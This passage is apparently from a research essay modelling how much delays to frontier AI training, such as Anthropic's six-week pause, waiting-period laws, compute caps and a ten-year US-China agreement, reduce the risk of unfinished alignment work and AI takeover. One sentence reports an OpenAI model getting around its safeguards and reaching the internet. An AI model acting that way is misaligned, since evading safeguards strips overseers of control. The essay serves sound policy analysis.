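That assumption explains why the number is so small. Researchers can keep testing new methods with the models they already have, and use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that help would have made research 6% faster, for example, they would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

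Delaying training while research continues also leaves a software overhang of unused methods, as annawang (2026) points out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. To avoid this, annawang would let training continue but restrict how companies may use a new model internally.

The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Another reason to suspect this is that pretraining has improved remarkably fast over the past year, according to OpenAI data that Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The more of AI's progress comes from pretraining, the more a company loses by postponing it. Still, the true delay is probably much closer to a few days than to six weeks.

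### The delay in the research-effort model

We can put both figures into the earlier model of research effort, assuming a three-year window and no AI labour. A delay removes only the part of the risk that comes from having less time, so the model is a better guide to a delay's effect than the gap between the risk estimates for early and late arrival. The field would do 1.73 units of research in the year after the window closes, so a six-week delay would add about 0.2 units.

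| Delay | Research added (units) | Chance that research is unfinished | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.0% | – |
| 2.5 days | 0.01 | 85.9% | 0.04 |
| Six weeks | 0.2 | 85.4% | 0.6 |
| One year | 1.7 | 81.8% | 4.2 |
| Two years | 3.8 | 78.2% | 7.8 |
| Ten years | 45 | 57.9% | 28 |

Because unfinished research doesn't always lead to catastrophe, each point in the last column lowers the total risk by only about a quarter of a point, using the earlier estimates for arrival before 2030, including the higher figures for incentives and disempowerment. A six-week delay would then reduce the total by about 0.15 points, a 2.5-day delay by about 0.01 and a ten-year delay by about 7. A reduction of 0.15 points would be large for one company's decision, but it would require that decision to delay the frontier by the full six weeks.

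The table doesn't support Amodei's hope that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. A delay that short would do so only if research on nearly critical models were much more productive than research is now. If it were ten times as productive, one extra year would lower the chance of unfinished research by 19 percentage points, and two years would lower it by 26. Such a gain in productivity is possible, given how much alignment researchers have learned from recent models, but nobody has measured it.

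### Staff and rivals

The calculation leaves out the employees who moved. Suppose the field has 1,000 full-time researchers, so 100 more add 10% of this year's effort annually. If they stay for three years, they add 0.3 units and lower the chance of unfinished research by 0.9 percentage points, more than a full six-week delay would. If they return to their old jobs after six weeks, they add about as much as the 2.5 days. The transfer could matter more than the delay if it lasts and if people who are good at building capable models are also good at aligning them. Moving them may also slow capabilities research a little.

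The calculation also leaves out rivals. Better security could protect whatever lead Anthropic has, since a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once. But if other companies saw the pause as a chance to get ahead, they might take more risks.

Other AI companies have mostly responded well so far. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, although Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had opposed one two days earlier (Parekh (2026), *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, but it did so because one of them had got around its safeguards and reached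 the internet, so we can't credit Anthropic's example.

Amodei expects that example to work through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and that this leads others to join the race. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up.

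A comment on StanislavKrym's post shows how a company that fears AI can still decide not to stop. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if their company builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower that chance by 20 percentage points. But if a general slowdown would raise it to 95%, stopping is the better choice when there is more than a 57% chance that everyone else follows, because 0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 60% is about 80%. The weakness in this reasoning is that every company can believe it is the safest, which gives each a reason to continue.

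### Rules that slow every American company

Amodei also proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60–90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. The law would apply to all the leading American companies and to each new model, so the delays would add up.

Lifland estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if it lasted throughout takeoff.

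In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. In the research-effort model, a 126-day delay lowers the chance of unfinished research by 1.6 percentage points.

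Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that a 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 km/h. Even if dangerous capabilities were six Claude generations away, and each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

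Capping the share of computing power that companies spend on capabilities research would have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring such a cap after companies disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors check the disclosures. In one example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to this research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

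The proposed cap would also make better use of the time than a pretraining pause, which would leave capabilities research running. The cap would free computing power for safety research and for customers. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

### Ten years by agreement

The longer-lasting plan they have in mind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development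 can go ahead safely, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

An agreement like this could delay the whole frontier and reduce the pressure to race, which no company can do alone. In the research-effort model, ten more years cut the chance that the research is unfinished from 86% to 58%. If trustworthy AI added 100 units of research during that decade, the chance would fall further, to 46%, and with 1,000 units to 24%.

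A ten-year delay may still be slightly too short. In the earlier example, there is a 50% chance that alignment needs fifteen consecutive years of work, and the delay gives researchers only thirteen. Without AI labour, the ten-year delay lowers the chance of failure from 93% to 79%. Two more years would lower it to 54%, because researchers would then have time to finish the sequential work. A delay long enough to finish a particular piece of work can therefore reduce the risk much more than one that ends just before.

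Such an agreement would be hard to get. One reader objected that *AI 2040* assumes American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and connect it with China by 2028, although politicians rarely think this way. But an agreement could be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. A 15% chance of a ten-year delay reduces the risk of unfinished research by about as much as a guaranteed one-year delay (0.15 × 28 = 4.2).

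### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) puts these possibilities in order. Each plan requires less political will than the one before and leaves less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and spends it on safety | 1–3 years |
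| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Essentially none |

Greenblatt's estimate of the risk of AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. This 68-point gap is far larger than the 28-point reduction from a ten-year delay in the research-effort model, but the plans differ in more than time. Under Plan A, governments take the danger seriously, while under Plan E almost nobody is trying to reduce it. Giving the developers in Plan E ten more years without changing anything else would probably reduce the risk by much less than 68 points.

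Anthropic's delay looks most like a small version of Plan C. Six weeks is less than the two-month minimum in Greenblatt's range, and Anthropic's capabilities research continues throughout. Greenblatt still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D. If he is right, how a company uses a short lead matters a great deal, and moving 100 people to safety work is a reasonable start.

### How much time alignment needs

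Amodei writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

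They disagree about delay largely because they disagree about alignment. The next table changes only the range of effort alignment might require, again with a three-year window and no AI labour.

| Effort required (units) | No delay | Two more years | Ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 10 | 44% | 13% | 0% |
| Between 1 and 10,000 | 86% | 78% | 58% |
| Between 10 and 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 77% |

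Someone who believes the first row should agree with Amodei that a year or two would help greatly, and that a decade would be more than anyone needs. If the last row is right, two years alone would achieve nothing, and only a long delay or a lot of AI labour would make a difference.

Amodei gives little argument for the optimistic view, and Mowshowitz criticizes him for simply asserting it. Mowshowitz also doubts that running a company carefully, with moderate extra caution, will be enough for superintelligence. The success of recent alignment experiments gives the first row some support, but only for failures that researchers can measure. The middle row seems a fairer summary of what people know. If it is right, a short delay would be useful but far from sufficient.

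Each week of delay is also more valuable when timelines are short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. With a one-year window, six extra weeks would lower the chance of unfinished research by 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.6, because so little research would otherwise get done. However, short timelines also leave less time to negotiate a delay.

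The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the project would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

### Objections to delay

Amodei's main worry about a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for longer than that.

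*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced methods and models to steal. If China were nine months behind and half its progress came from these sources, it would take eighteen months to catch up with a paused American frontier. The figure of one half is a guess, but the argument suggests that the United States could safely pause for longer than its present lead. It doesn't support a ten-year pause, so the objection is still strong against a long pause by one country, though much weaker against an agreement that includes China.

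A delay would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. We can make a rough comparison by assuming that superintelligence would prevent all deaths at once and that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and a one-year delay lowers the total risk by about one percentage point in the research-effort model. If we count only people alive today, the number of deaths during the delay nearly equals the expected number it would prevent. The delay looks much better if we count future generations, or if cures would arrive gradually anyway.

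Some delays also preserve more of the benefits than others. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. In *AI 2040*, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s despite the agreement.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) warns that a pause might never end, because AI progress depends on rising investment, investors are easily frightened, and lost momentum would be hard to recover. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. But AI would still progress, though more slowly, if investment fell, because computers would continue to improve. Companies could also keep earning money from existing models, which gives investors a reason to stay.

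Another objection is that alignment research needs progress in capabilities. *AI pause will likely backfire* points out that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. As Amodei argues, the objection matters less now that researchers have better models to study. It is stronger against a ten-year halt, because researchers might learn most of what they can from today's models well before the halt ended.

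Finally, a delay could add to the overhang of computing power and software, and so speed up later progress. This objection conflicts with wolajacy's, at least for computing power, because companies would buy fewer chips if investors lost interest. It is most serious when governments restrict training but allow companies to keep buying chips and improving their methods. If such an agreement collapsed after eight years, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once, and takeoff might be faster than if nobody had paused. Greenblatt's Plan A reduces this danger by spending the ten years on a slow, controlled takeoff, which would also give alignment researchers new systems to study.
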